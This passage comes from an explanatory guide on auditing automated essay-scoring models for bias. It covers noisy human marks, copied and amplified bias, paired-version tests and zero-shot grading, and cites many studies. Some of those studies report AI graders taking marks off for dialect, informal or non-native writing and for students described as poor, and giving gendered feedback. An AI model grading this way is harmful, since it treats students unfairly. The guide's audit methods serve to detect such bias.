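In the example, this is 0.5 × 1, which accounts for the whole half-mark gap. If four teachers had marked every essay independently and the auditor had used their average, only 20% of the variation would be noise and the gap would shrink to 0.2 marks. Noise always makes the model appear to penalize the group with the lower average, so it can hide a real penalty against the group with the higher average.

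To estimate the noise, the school needs two marks on some essays. Half the average squared difference between the two marks is the variance of the noise in one mark. RSMTool uses this variance to estimate how well a model predicts the score an essay would get if the marking weren't noisy. But its conditional difference still controls for the noisy human mark, so the auditor has to correct for the noise separately.

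The reverse check is whether human marks differ between groups among essays with the same model score. Debelak and Ziegler (2026), in *Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring*, treat this as a separate definition of fairness, called sufficiency. If Model 1 were perfect and the teachers' marks noisy, native speakers and English learners with a model score of 2.75 would both have an average teacher mark of 2.75. If the teachers' marks were exact, as in the table of eight essays, the native speaker with a model score of 2.75 would have a mark of 2 and the English learner a mark of 3. Noise in the human marks doesn't distort this comparison, but noise in the model's scores does, so it is best to make both comparisons.

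### A copied bias passes every comparison

Suppose all the teachers take half a mark off essays by English learners, and a model reproduces the teachers' marks exactly. The school also has reference scores for the same essays.

| | Native speakers | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| Reference scores | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Teachers' marks | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A model that copies the teachers | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| A model that marks fairly | 3.5 | 3.0 |

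If the auditor uses the teachers' marks as H, then M − H is zero for every essay the copying model scores. The standardised mean difference, the squared errors in both groups, and the overall and conditional differences are therefore all zero. The model passes even though it gives every English learner half a mark too little.

The fair model fails this test because it scores English learners half a mark higher than the teachers did. If the marks have a standard deviation of 1, this difference is five times the limit. A developer who lowered the English learners' scores to pass the test would reintroduce the teachers' bias.

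When the reference score is used as H, the same formulas give the right answer, which is that the copying model scores English learners 0.5 too low and the fair model scores them exactly right. Loukina and colleagues acknowledge that their human scores could contain a bias the model would learn, but for simplicity they set that possibility aside and treat the scores as the gold standard. Most studies of this kind also treat human scores as the gold standard, without mentioning the possible bias.

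If the school has no reference scores, it can use an outside measure of ability, such as a reading test that a machine marks from a fixed answer key. Suppose that among students who scored about 60% on the reading test, the model's essay scores average 3.2 for native speakers and 2.7 for English learners. If the teachers' marks differ by the same 0.5, the model probably learned the gap from them. The gap may still be fair, because English learners may read better than they write. A noisy reading test also distorts the comparison, just as noisy marks do.

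Under the framework by Williamson and colleagues, as Wilkens and colleagues summarise it, a model's scores should relate to outside measures in the same way as human scores do. A model that has copied its graders' bias satisfies that condition. An auditor looking for this bias can instead check whether students from different groups who have the same result on an outside measure get the same score from the model.

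### What published comparisons have found

Most studies use ordinary human marks as H, so they test for bias that the model adds. Wilkens and colleagues' study of French certification essays is unusual because part of it used much more careful marks. They trained eight kinds of model and tested for bias related to the candidates' gender, the language they use in daily life and the type of writing task. On the full set of 27,683 essays, none of the three R² measures showed a bias.

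They then sorted the essays by how well the two graders had agreed. The models showed small biases only on the 791 essays where the graders were two levels apart. On those essays, language explained 20% of the variation in squared error for one kind of model, 15% of the overall difference for another and 11% of the conditional difference. The type of task explained 10% to 13% for some models. The models showed no gender bias, even on these essays.

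The biases may be due to chance. The researchers trained ten versions of each kind of model and tested each version on a tenth of the data, which would include only about 80 of these essays, from speakers of many languages. They note that the bias appeared in just one of the ten versions. It also isn't clear what the model's "error" measures when two graders are two levels apart, because at least one of them is wrong. The researchers found no bias on the 961 essays with at least nine graders each. This is better evidence, though it doesn't rule out a bias that French examiners share.

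Group comparisons also miss unfairness to people who don't belong to any recorded group. Wilkens and colleagues read some of the essays that the models had misjudged badly, including two whose writers would not fit any group that a school records. One writer spelled French by ear (*mont sanc* for *mon sac*, "my bag"). The other regularly typed *è* for *e*, perhaps because of a keyboard problem or poor eyesight, but a native speaker could easily understand the essay.

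Debelak and Ziegler propose a set of tests for any scoring model. They test reliability by splitting each essay in two to see whether the halves get similar scores, and by adding a few typing errors to see whether the score changes. They test validity by comparing the model with human graders and checking that the score falls when the text is damaged more heavily. For fairness, they recommend at least comparing the model's accuracy and average signed error across groups.

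They demonstrated the tests on 12,976 essays from the ASAP collection, using a small language model. The data contain no information about the students, so they compared the eight essay topics instead. One version of the model predicted only whether an essay would score above or below the middle of the scale, in effect a pass or a fail. On new essays, it agreed with the graders 92% of the time on topic 4 and 73% on topic 8. On topic 8, it passed half of the essays that the graders had failed, and its overall pass rate was 12 percentage points higher than the graders'.

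A second version, trained on the same essays, predicted the mark itself. Its average error on each topic was between −0.01 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Debelak and Ziegler concluded that it had no systematic bias. They attribute the first version's errors to a tendency to choose the more common outcome when a case is unclear. Most essays on topic 8 pass, so that version passes the doubtful ones too. An auditor should therefore test the result that students actually receive, because a model can look fair on average scores but unfair on passes and fails.

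Debelak and Ziegler call their example an illustration of the method, and it isn't evidence about any group of students. But if different classes in a school write on different topics, a model that scores one topic too generously is unfair to everyone who wrote on another.

An earlier study, *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* by Yang, Raković and colleagues (2024), did compare groups of students. It tested nine scoring methods on 20,626 American essays on 12 topics. The data included each student's gender, race or ethnicity, economic disadvantage, disability and English-learner status. Bias was most often connected with economic status, and less often with gender.

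Yang and colleagues ran 324 tests on economic status (nine methods, 12 topics and three measures), and 50 were significant. Chance alone would produce about 16. But 22 of the 50 came from one method, an older neural network. Their most accurate method, a fine-tuned language model, showed significant bias only on the conditional measure, and only for three topics. For those topics, economic status explained 1.5% to 2.6% of the variation in the model's errors. Poorer students in such data tend to get lower marks, so noise in the human marks could account for some of this effect.

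Later results on the same collection of essays are hard to reconcile with these. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* reports standardised mean differences for a fine-tuned model of −0.36 for economically disadvantaged students, −0.51 for students with disabilities and −0.59 for English learners. If the model scored disadvantaged students that far below their human marks, economic status would explain a large part of its errors, but Yang and colleagues found no significant overall difference on any topic for either of their fine-tuned language models. The later paper may have calculated its figures differently, and an auditor shouldn't treat them as typical until someone reproduces them.

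*Content vs. Form* (2026) discusses why economic status might matter. It notes that scoring models can give a lot of weight to polish and academic register, which may depend on a student's background. Whether that is a bias depends on what the rubric is supposed to reward.

### When the model widens the gap

A model can also make a gap larger than the one in its training labels, which researchers call bias amplification. The clearest study of it in grading is by Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, and concerns English learners who give excellent answers. They measured amplification like this:

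amplification = gap in the model's scores − gap in the human marks

The gap is the share of native or fluent speakers who get the top mark, minus the share of English learners who do. Suppose graders give the top mark to 300 of 1,000 fluent speakers and 100 of 1,000 English learners, a gap of 20 percentage points. The model gives a lower mark to 40 of those 300 fluent speakers and the top mark to 40 others whom the graders marked lower, so their total is still 300. It gives a lower mark to 30 of the 100 English learners and the top mark to only 18 others, so their total falls to 88. The model's gap is 21.2 points, and the amplification is the 1.2-point increase over the graders' gap.

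Wang and colleagues used eighth-graders' short answers from the California Science Test. Human graders had marked each answer 0, 1 or 2. They chose five questions with about 200,000 answers each, roughly 30,000 of them by English learners. To imitate an ordinary question with little data, they trained the model on only 1% of the training answers. That left about 5 to 26 top-scoring answers by English learners per question. They kept the test set large so they could measure the result precisely, and trained the model ten times per question from different random starts.

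The model widened the gap on all five questions by 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points, making the gaps 3.4% to 9.0% larger than those in the human marks. The effect is small, but the researchers found it statistically significant for every question, and it affects English learners who had earned the top mark.

Wang and colleagues propose that the cause is a shortage of top answers by English learners in the training data. Training minimises the total error, which a few answers among more than a thousand hardly affect. The model therefore learns what a top answer looks like almost entirely from fluent speakers, and may treat their phrasing as part of what makes an answer good. An English learner who explains the science correctly in different words then gets a lower score.

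To test whether a scarcity of top-scoring answers by English learners causes the amplification, the researchers added 20 more real ones to the training set. Amplification fell clearly on three questions (from 0.97 to 0.25 points on one of them), barely changed on a fourth and rose slightly on the fifth. The BRIDGE method instead adds fluent speakers' top answers that a language model has rewritten in the style of English learners. It reduced amplification on four of the five questions and increased it slightly on the other. Scarcity therefore seems to be part of the cause but perhaps not all of it.

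The way the model chose a mark may also have contributed. It was trained to choose among three marks, and such a model ordinarily outputs the most likely one. Suppose that, among answers the model can't classify with certainty, 60% of those that read like a fluent speaker's deserve the top mark, compared with 40% of those that read like an English learner's. The model will give the top mark to all of the first kind and none of the second, which turns a gap of 20 percentage points into one of 100. Debelak and Ziegler describe the same tendency to favor the common outcome.

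*Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in essays. Among essays that human graders had scored above 0.8, a standard fine-tuned language model was about 0.20 harsher on second-language writers than on native speakers, and a newer model was about 0.10 harsher. Because the comparison is between essays with similar human marks, noise in those marks could explain part of the gap.

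Amplification adds to any bias the model inherited. If teachers mark English learners 0.5 too low and the model takes off another 0.1, comparing the model's scores with the teachers' marks reveals only the 0.1. Wang and colleagues didn't ask whether the gap in the California marks was fair.

### Small groups and many comparisons

The size of the smallest group mainly determines how small a bias an audit can detect. Suppose the difference between the model's score and the human mark typically varies by 0.7 marks from essay to essay. With 900 native speakers and 100 English learners in the test set, the overall difference between the groups is accurate to within about 0.15 marks. With only 25 English learners, the margin is 0.28. For a margin of 0.05, the school would need at least about 750 English learners, however many native speakers it had. A reference set with 100 essays from each group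 has a margin of about 0.19, which is enough to find a half-mark bias but not a bias of 0.1.

A fixed limit works badly for small groups. The test set in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* included only 73 essays by American Indian and Alaskan Native students. If the human marks have a standard deviation of 1 and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.7, a completely fair model would exceed the limit of 0.1 about one time in five for a group that size. This group's standardised mean difference went from −0.43 to −0.21 when the researcher changed the model's input. The figure for English learners, who wrote 914 of the test essays, moved only from −0.59 to −0.54.

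The students a model might grade unfairly can be even rarer. Wang and colleagues note that a typical question on the California test has about 200 answers by English learners, and on 60% of such questions, 10 or fewer of those answers earned the top mark. If a developer sets aside a fifth of the data for testing, the test set will contain two or three of these top-scoring answers. That is too few to show whether the model treats such students fairly, so the developer has to combine several questions or collect more answers from the group.

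Debelak and Ziegler advise auditors to look at combinations of groups as well, such as girls who are learning English and speak Spanish at home. A model can be fair to girls and to English learners on average and still be unfair to this group. But every extra condition makes the group smaller and the result less certain.

An auditor who tests ten groups on four measures makes 40 comparisons, and at the usual 5% standard about two will be significant even if the model is fair. On topic 8, the model wrongly passed 29 essays and wrongly failed 11. An imbalance that large would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time on a single topic, but the chance of finding at least one among eight topics is about 5%.

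The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so with eight topics the threshold for each is about 0.6%. This makes false alarms rarer but real biases harder to find, which is a poor trade-off when the groups are already small. It is usually better to choose two or three main comparisons before looking at the data, and to use new essays to check any other differences that turn up.

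Training also adds uncertainty. On one of the California questions, amplification averaged 0.73 points over the ten runs but typically varied by 0.66 from run to run, so a developer who trained the model once could easily have seen none. A claim about a training method therefore needs more than one run. If a model is already in use, the auditor should test that particular version, since students get its scores and not the average of ten.

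## Changing the student's work to see what moves the score

When a model scores English learners below native speakers, the two groups' essays may differ in quality as well as style, and comparing the groups never fully separates these differences. An auditor can separate them with a paired-version test, which involves editing a piece of work to change only a feature that should not matter and having the model score both versions. Any reliable difference between the scores then comes from the edit.

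The test is easier to run on a model than on teachers. A teacher who has marked one version of an essay will recognise the other, but scoring one version doesn't affect how a trained model scores the other. Scoring a few hundred more essays also takes little computing time.

### How to run the test

Suppose the school with five teachers has trained its model on their marks and wants to know whether the model penalizes chatty essays.

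1. Choose the feature and check it against the rubric. The school's rubric doesn't mention formality, so a chatty style should not affect the mark.
2. Write the matched versions, starting from real essays of every standard. An editor makes half of them more formal and the other half chattier. Edited text may be slightly better or worse than a student's own, and working in both directions cancels that effect.
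3. Have people confirm that the content is equal. Two readers who don't know which version is the original list the claims and evidence in each, and the school drops any pair whose lists differ.
4. Score each version on its own, without rounding. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models showed more bias when they saw a tweet in dialect next to the same message in standard English. Students' essays don't arrive in such pairs, so a side-by-side test would exaggerate the problem.
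5. Subtract one score from the other within each pair, and average the differences.

The school should also include an edit that ought to lower the mark, such as putting the sentences in random order. A model that gives nearly everything the same score will pass any paired-version test, so the auditor needs to check that some edit changes the score. Wang, Hu and Zhao (2024), in *Beyond Agreement*, made such edits to English learners' essays. The small language models they fine-tuned on human scores responded to language errors and simpler wording but had trouble detecting when an essay's logical order was broken.

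### A worked example

The school starts with eight pairs.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal version | 3.4 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 3.35 |
| Chatty version | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 2.8 | 3.05 |
| Difference | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 |

The model takes an average of 0.3 marks off the chatty versions. The differences have a standard deviation of about 0.245. Dividing that by the square root of the number of pairs gives a standard error of 0.087. With so few pairs, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors either way, so the penalty is probably between 0.1 and 0.5 marks.

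The pairing makes this precision possible. If the school compared the eight formal versions with the eight chatty ones as if they were unrelated essays, the interval would run from about −0.4 to 1.0, because the essays differ from one another in quality far more than the two versions of each essay do.

For larger tests, the number of pairs needed for a given margin of error is roughly:

pairs = (2 × standard deviation of the differences ÷ margin)²

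For a margin of 0.05 marks, the school needs (0.49 ÷ 0.05)², or about 96 pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting a penalty, it should replace the 2 with 2.8 and the margin with the size of the penalty, which gives about 50 pairs for a penalty of 0.1 marks and 190 for one of 0.05.

The school should also look at the change in each essay's score. An average penalty of 0.3 marks could mean that every chatty essay loses 0.3, or that one in ten loses 3 and the rest lose nothing.

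### Tests of style and dialect

Most recent tests of this kind have used general language models that are given instructions in a prompt and have not been trained on any particular school's marks. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested two of them, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers wrote 60 good answers, 20 each for mathematics, Python programming and argumentative essays. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar errors, once in informal language and once with phrasing typical of non-native speakers. The models marked each answer from 1 to 10. The prompt told them not to penalise grammar, style or informal language, but they still did so on the essays.

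| Change to the essay | Average marks lost, Llama | Average marks lost, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six penalties were statistically significant. In programming the models took off almost nothing, and in mathematics the only significant penalty was the 0.40 marks Qwen took off for non-native phrasing.

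Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the models graded mathematics and programming fairly, but twenty pairs are too few to rule out a moderate penalty, though they are enough to detect one of 1.90. Llama took an average of 0.35 marks off informal mathematics answers, and the published figures imply a 95% interval from about −0.3 to 1.0, so the true penalty could be a whole mark. The original answers were also all good; the researchers themselves gave them marks from 7 to 10. The models might treat style differently in a half-right answer, where it is less clear what the student understood.

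In *Nonstandard English and the Automated Scoring of Open-Ended Math Problems*, Siedahmed, Kodwani and colleagues (2025) found 394 real students' mathematics answers containing one of four grammatical features of African American Vernacular English, a dialect with its own grammatical rules. One feature is "done" for "did", as in "He done more than Andre." In each answer, a researcher replaced the feature with the standard form and left the rest unchanged, including misspellings and other dialect features. GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted with a rubric but did not train, scored both versions from 0 to 4.

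The dialect versions scored 0.02 lower on average, with an interval from 0.13 lower to 0.09 higher. This is good evidence against a large penalty for a single feature. The interval should probably be narrower, because it is about as wide as one calculated by treating the two sets of answers as unrelated, which is the mistake in the worked example. When the researchers compared two prompts on the same answers, their margins were only 0.03 to 0.05.

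The second prompt included a description of the dialect and an instruction not to grade on it. Scores rose by 0.34 on the original answers and by 0.26 on the standardised ones. But the prompt's description of a top answer also dropped the requirement for a complete explanation, so the increase may come from an easier rubric.

### Tests of gender and student descriptions

The same method can test whether information about the student changes the score. *BAIS* (Mishra, 2023) describes an early test in which Melissa Warr, Nicole Oster and Roger Isaac gave ChatGPT 3.5, also a prompted model, identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the writer. Scores for students described as Black and as white did not differ significantly, and both were higher than when the prompt left race out. But students described as poor or at public schools scored well below those described as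 rich and at elite private schools. An audit that varied only the student's stated race would have missed this difference.

According to the published abstract by Warr and colleagues, bias was also more likely when the description changed within a single chat. The model could then see both descriptions, as in a side-by-side comparison, so an auditor should start a new chat for each version.

Some newer studies examine written feedback instead of scores. In *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2026) took 600 real essays and swapped gendered words, such as "he" for "she", using a list of 192 word pairs. They then prompted six models for feedback, converted each response into numbers that represent its meaning, and measured how far apart the responses were. To see how much feedback varies by chance, they also submitted 300 unedited essays twice.

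Changing male words in the essay to female ones shifted the feedback from all six models by a small to medium amount, but the reverse change had no clear effect. When the researchers kept the essay the same and described the writer as either John at a boys' school or Emily at a girls' school, three of the six models gave different feedback.

A shift in meaning isn't necessarily unfair, and feedback that repeats a student's words will change when the words do. The researchers also report that GPT-4o mini used slightly more language that supports a student's independence, such as "you could", for John (28.0 per 100 words) than for Emily (27.1), and less for a student with neutral details (25.5) than for either. These results are better evidence that gendered words affect feedback than that the feedback favours boys, and the study didn't measure scores.

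Descriptions of the student can also change what the feedback is about. Stanford researchers gave four prompted models 600 middle-school essays, then resubmitted each one 12 times with different descriptions of the writer, according to FutureEd's *AI Essay Feedback Differs by Student Race and Gender, Study Finds*. Their paper, *Marked Pedagogies* (2026), reports that feedback for students described as English learners concentrated on grammar and spelling, while feedback without that description dealt more with ideas and structure. A school that checked only scores could miss a difference like this.

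### Testing a model trained on human scores

*Content vs. Form* applies the method to models that did learn from human scores. The researchers trained one model on scores for richer students' essays and another on scores for poorer students' essays, using 20,759 essays in all. They then told GPT-4o to rewrite each essay at six levels of writing quality without changing the content, and had the trained models score the rewrites.

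On a scale from 1 to 6, the richer students' original essays averaged 0.67 points higher. When every essay appeared in the same set of styles, a gap of about 0.46 points remained. The researchers attribute that remaining gap to content, about 0.17 points to style, and the last 0.03 to differences between the two trained models.

So these models reward style, and richer students gain from it. But the human graders used a version of the SAT essay rubric, which gives credit for skilful use of language, so some or all of the 0.17 may reflect skill that the graders were supposed to reward. No human graded the rewrites, so the study can't show whether people would have scored them as the models did.

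### What can go wrong with the pairs

An edit can change more than its author intended. In one of the mathematics answers, a student wrote that "no one can't pay no more than 12$ dollars". In the dialect, this means nobody can pay more than $12. The standardised version read "any one can pay more than 12$ dollars", which means the opposite. Du and colleagues checked their edits by hand, but one example changes "Seagoing Cowboys" to "Seagoing Cowgirls". The Seagoing Cowboys were real people who looked after livestock on relief ships in the 1940s, so the edit may have introduced a factual error.

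Rewrites by language models need the same checks. In *Content vs. Form*, GPT-4o both wrote the rewrites and checked them, rejecting fewer than 4% at any level. One original paragraph mentions the view that teachers should design summer projects so that students can learn over the summer. In the most polished version, such projects provide "a structured opportunity for summer learning", which is arguably a better reason. Wang, Hu and Zhao also measured vocabulary, sentence length and error rates before and after their edits. Those measurements can confirm that an edit changed what it was meant to, but people still need to compare the arguments.

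Some edited versions contain language that no student would write. For *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write in the dialect and compared the results with interviews and tweets by people likely to speak it. The models usually underused its grammatical features and sometimes put them in the wrong places. Llama used "be" for habitual actions, as in "He be doing too much", 14% as often as people did. The models also added stereotyped stories about poverty and crime. If a school tests its grading model on such text, the model may lower scores because of the caricature, or it may show no penalty and still penalize real dialect. It is safer to start from students' own dialect writing and have someone who knows the dialect make the edits.

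Cues about background are easy to overdo as well. In *Dollar General or Whole Foods?*, a 2026 conference paper, eight prompted models graded two sets of mathematics work with the same intended answers. One set mentioned Whole Foods, a Tesla and violin recitals, and the other mentioned Dollar General, a pickup truck and quinceañeras (a Latin American celebration of a girl's fifteenth birthday). The second set suggests ethnicity as well as income, so a difference in scores couldn't be attributed to either one. In the printed example, one answer is also missing its last digit. If the models received the answer in that form, a lower score for it would be justified.

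The study also had only one pair. Each model graded both versions 30 times, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Dollar General version 10 points lower on average. Thirty repeats accurately measure how that model scores this pair, but they don't show how it would score a different one. The blog post *genai is racist period* (2024) has the same limitation. It changed one word in a single passage, to mention either rap or classical music, and had five prompted models each grade the passage 100 times in total. Every model scored the classical version higher, by 0.1 to 2.2 points out of 100. A hundred different passages, each graded once in both versions, would have been far more informative. Five of the eight models in the mathematics study gave full marks to both versions every time, although each version contained errors worth a third of the marks. Because those models missed the errors, their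 equal scores don't show that they are unbiased.

A penalty is a bias only if the rubric doesn't call for it. Wang, Hu and Zhao compared the rubrics of four major English tests and a research collection of learners' essays, and all five reward correct grammar and varied vocabulary. A model that takes marks off for grammar errors on those tests is working as intended, whereas Jadhav and colleagues' models had instructions to ignore such errors. If a rubric requires "correct grammar", the school has to decide before testing the model whether "He done more than Andre" is incorrect.

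A bias can also be spread over many small features. If a model takes off 0.03 marks for each of ten features of a dialect, a student who uses all ten loses 0.3 marks. But with the variation in the worked example, a test that changes one feature at a time needs more than 500 pairs to detect each penalty reliably. The model may also react only when several features appear together. Siedahmed and colleagues changed only one feature per answer, so their result doesn't rule out a penalty for the dialect as a whole. A school should first change all the features at once to measure the total penalty, then change them separately if it wants to know which ones matter.

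### Giving the same pairs to the graders

A paired-version test finds what changes a model's score, but it can't show that the model learned this from the teachers who graded its training data. The models that Jadhav and colleagues tested gave lower scores to informal essays even though they hadn't been trained on any school's marks. The researchers suggest that the cause is general training on mostly formal text, but they didn't test this.

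The school should therefore have its teachers mark the same pairs. The two versions in each pair should go to different teachers, and each teacher should mark equal numbers of formal and chatty versions. The teachers' result will be less precise than the model's. If two teachers' marks for the same essay typically differ by about 0.8, 100 pairs give a margin of about 0.16, compared with about 0.05 for the model.

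Siedahmed and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which researchers edited an essay and human graders took more marks off for dialect grammar than for bad writing. In a follow-up, GPT-4 was slightly less biased than the human graders.

| Average taken off chatty versions by the teachers | Average taken off by the model | What the school can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | The model has not picked up the teachers' penalty |
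| 0 | 0.3 | The penalty probably came from something other than a dislike of chattiness among these teachers |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | The model may have learned the penalty from the teachers |

The second conclusion depends on the teachers marking the pairs as they marked the training data, so the school should mix the pairs into their ordinary marking, as with any re-marking.

Even when the model's penalty matches the teachers', the model may have had it before being trained on their marks, especially if it is built on a general language model. To find out, the school has to score the same pairs with a model that was not trained on those marks.

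## Comparing a trained model with zero-shot grading

If a school's model takes 0.3 marks off chatty essays, just as its teachers do, the school needs to know how a model would grade without those teachers' marks to tell whether it learned the penalty from them. The school can have a general language model grade from the rubric alone, or use the model its developer started from, before any training on the marks. Both will have biases of their own, but a zero-shot grader can't inherit these teachers' biases because it has no link to them.

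### Where a zero-shot grader's habits come from

Some of a language model's habits come from its general training, much of which is on edited, formal text. Developers then tune the model on human preferences by having people compare pairs of answers and making the preferred kind more likely. Those people mostly judged a chatbot's answers, not essays by 14-year-olds, but if they liked a polished tone, the model may give polished essays higher grades.

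*Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) describes a bias that could not have come from local teachers. Eight AI evaluators scored the same content in different languages. Some were prompted language models, and others were reward models, which developers train to predict which answers people prefer. Both kinds gave different scores depending on the language. For the prompted models, the difference was about 0.4 to 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, though some of it could reflect translation quality.

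General training also lets a model pick up clues about the writer. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o whether the writers of 5,592 American essays were native speakers. It was right about 82% of the time, while always answering "native" would have been right 90% of the time. But on the one topic with many non-native writers, it was right 86% of the time, compared with 75% for always answering "native".

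GPT-4o's scoring errors were larger for non-native writers when it had correctly identified them as non-native. But it identified and scored the essays in separate sessions, and the essays that are easiest to identify probably contain the most language errors. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o scored writers differently because they were non-native.

The prompt is the easiest source to test because anyone can change it. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) told 17 open models to act as strict graders on two computer-science exams. For 14 of them, the average error rose to 8 marks or more, and three stopped grading. The researchers traced these effects to two sentences about withholding credit, not to the stern tone. They then fine-tuned five small models on about 3,900 graded answers. After fine-tuning, harsh instructions changed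 the average error by at most 0.32, so severity depended largely on the labels rather than the prompt.

A fuller rubric doesn't reliably bring a zero-shot grader closer to human marks. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B either the scoring scale alone or the full rubric. On American school essays with a single overall mark, the model's marks were 0.39 below the human graders' with the scale alone and 0.05 below with the rubric. On essays by English learners, which needed six separate marks, the rubric widened the average shortfall from 0.66 to 0.83.

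The model was much harsher on some traits of the English learners' essays than on others. With the short prompt, it marked grammar 1.04 points below the human graders but cohesion only 0.12 below, on a scale from 1 to 5. Kucia and colleagues suggest that the model applied a native speaker's standard because the prompt contained nothing about the writers. A school that looks only at the average of the six marks will see a moderately severe grader and miss the large deduction for grammar.

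### How graded examples bring a teacher's standard back

Few-shot grading puts a teacher's marks into the prompt, and recent studies show that this changes the scores. In a bioinformatics course described in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025), models given only examples graded by teaching assistants were too generous. When models were given both the examples and the rubric, scores fell between those from either alone.

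The choice of examples in the prompt also affects the grades. In *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026), models graded several sample texts, seeing the correct grade after each one, before they graded the candidate's essay. When a program chose samples similar to that essay, very good or very bad samples often pulled its grade towards those of the latest samples. A fixed set of one perfect, one average and one failed text avoided the problem. *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading* (2026) also warns that results depend on the choice and order of examples.

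Adding more examples to the prompt can help. In *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, GPT-4o agreed better with human graders when given ten examples than when given two, four, six or eight. A larger set also reduces the influence of any single odd mark if the examples come from several graders, but ten examples from one harsh teacher only make that teacher's standard clearer.

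A school can measure how much one teacher's standard affects the model's scores by keeping the example essays in the prompt the same and changing only their marks. Suppose the harsh teacher's marks on four example essays average 1 point below a colleague's. The school grades 100 new essays twice, once with each set of marks in the prompt. If the average score is 0.4 points lower with the harsh teacher's marks, 40% of the difference in severity has carried over to the model's scores. To test for the chattiness penalty, the school would change only the marks on the chatty examples, then score matched chatty and formal essays.

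A correction set is another way to bring back the teacher's standard. The school has a teacher mark a few dozen essays, calculates the average difference between the zero-shot scores and the teacher's marks, and adjusts every later score by that amount. If the zero-shot scores average 3.4 and the harsh teacher's marks average 2.9, the school subtracts 0.5 from every score. This carries over all of the teacher's severity but not the teacher's dislike of chattiness, because changing every score by the same amount leaves the gap between chatty and formal essays unchanged.

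A small set of marked essays is enough to get most of the benefit of this method. On Brazilian essays marked out of 1,000, Sunkavalli found that the typical error of 12 models was 191 points without correction. It fell to 167 points with 10 marked essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The remaining errors varied from essay to essay, so no constant correction could remove them.

Zero-shot scores are often bunched together as well, and a school may want to stretch them to match the spread of its teachers' marks. Stretching also enlarges any penalty in the scores. Corsi and colleagues averaged three models' marks and had to stretch the results by a factor of 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university. At those factors, a dialect penalty of 0.10 becomes 0.14 to 0.21.

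### The ETS study of GPT-4o

The best-known evidence of group bias in zero-shot grading comes from Johnson and Zhang (2024), in *Examining the Responsible Use of Zero-Shot AI Approaches to Scoring Essays*. They had GPT-4o, a May 2024 model long since superseded, score 13,121 essays by American students in grades 8 to 12. They gave it the same six-point scoring guide the human graders used, but no graded examples or information about the students' race.

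According to the Hechinger Report's coverage of a draft of the study, GPT-4o's scores averaged 2.8 and the human graders' scores averaged 3.7. GPT-4o scored Asian American students about 1.1 points lower than the human graders did (3.2 versus 4.3), and white, Black and Hispanic students about 0.9 points lower. Asian American students still had the highest average from GPT-4o, and the researchers could not explain why their scores dropped more.

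Another possible explanation for the gap is that GPT-4o hardly ever gave top marks. Human graders awarded 732 sixes and GPT-4o awarded three, so any group with many excellent essays would lose more marks, whoever its members were. An essay that drops from a 6 to a 4 loses 2 marks, which is 1.1 more than the usual deduction. For sixes alone to produce the extra 0.2-mark deduction for Asian American students, they would have to be about 18 percentage points more common among those students than among the others. Human graders gave a six to only 5.6% of all the essays, so the missing sixes probably explain only part of the gap. Fives also matter, because GPT-4o gave a 3 to 1,221 essays that human graders had given a 5.

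The equal deductions for the other groups also need checking. A commenter on the article calculated that GPT-4o gave white students 77% of their human average, and Black and Hispanic students 73%. With deductions of about 0.9, this implies human averages of roughly 3.9 and 3.3. A model that compresses all marks towards the middle should deduct more from the group with the higher average, but GPT-4o deducted about the same from both. Either it compressed only the marks of the very best essays, or the compression hid a penalty against Black and Hispanic students. An auditor could tell which from the conditional score difference, corrected for noise in the human scores.

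A follow-up with a different prompt found little group bias. Burleigh, Holmes and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Limitations and Bias in ChatGPT Essay Scores*, had GPT-4o score about 5,200 essays from another American collection. The prompt included one example essay for each mark and the percentage of essays that had received it. GPT-4o's average score was close to the human average for every group, and the difference was not significant for Asian and Pacific Islander students.

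The examples may explain the improvement, but the essays were also different, and the percentages may have helped just as much. The follow-up is also weak evidence about the missing sixes. GPT-4o gave none this time, but according to the prompt only 0.61% of the essays in this collection had earned one, so few essays in any group could have lost a six.

### Zero-shot grading with newer models

Models from 2026 still differ widely in severity. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (2026) tested models on answers from GCSEs, the exams most pupils in England take at 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. On English essays, the models agreed with an examiner more closely than the examiners agreed with each other. Their severity still varied, with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 among the most neutral and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B the harshest. The English results come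 from only eight questions.

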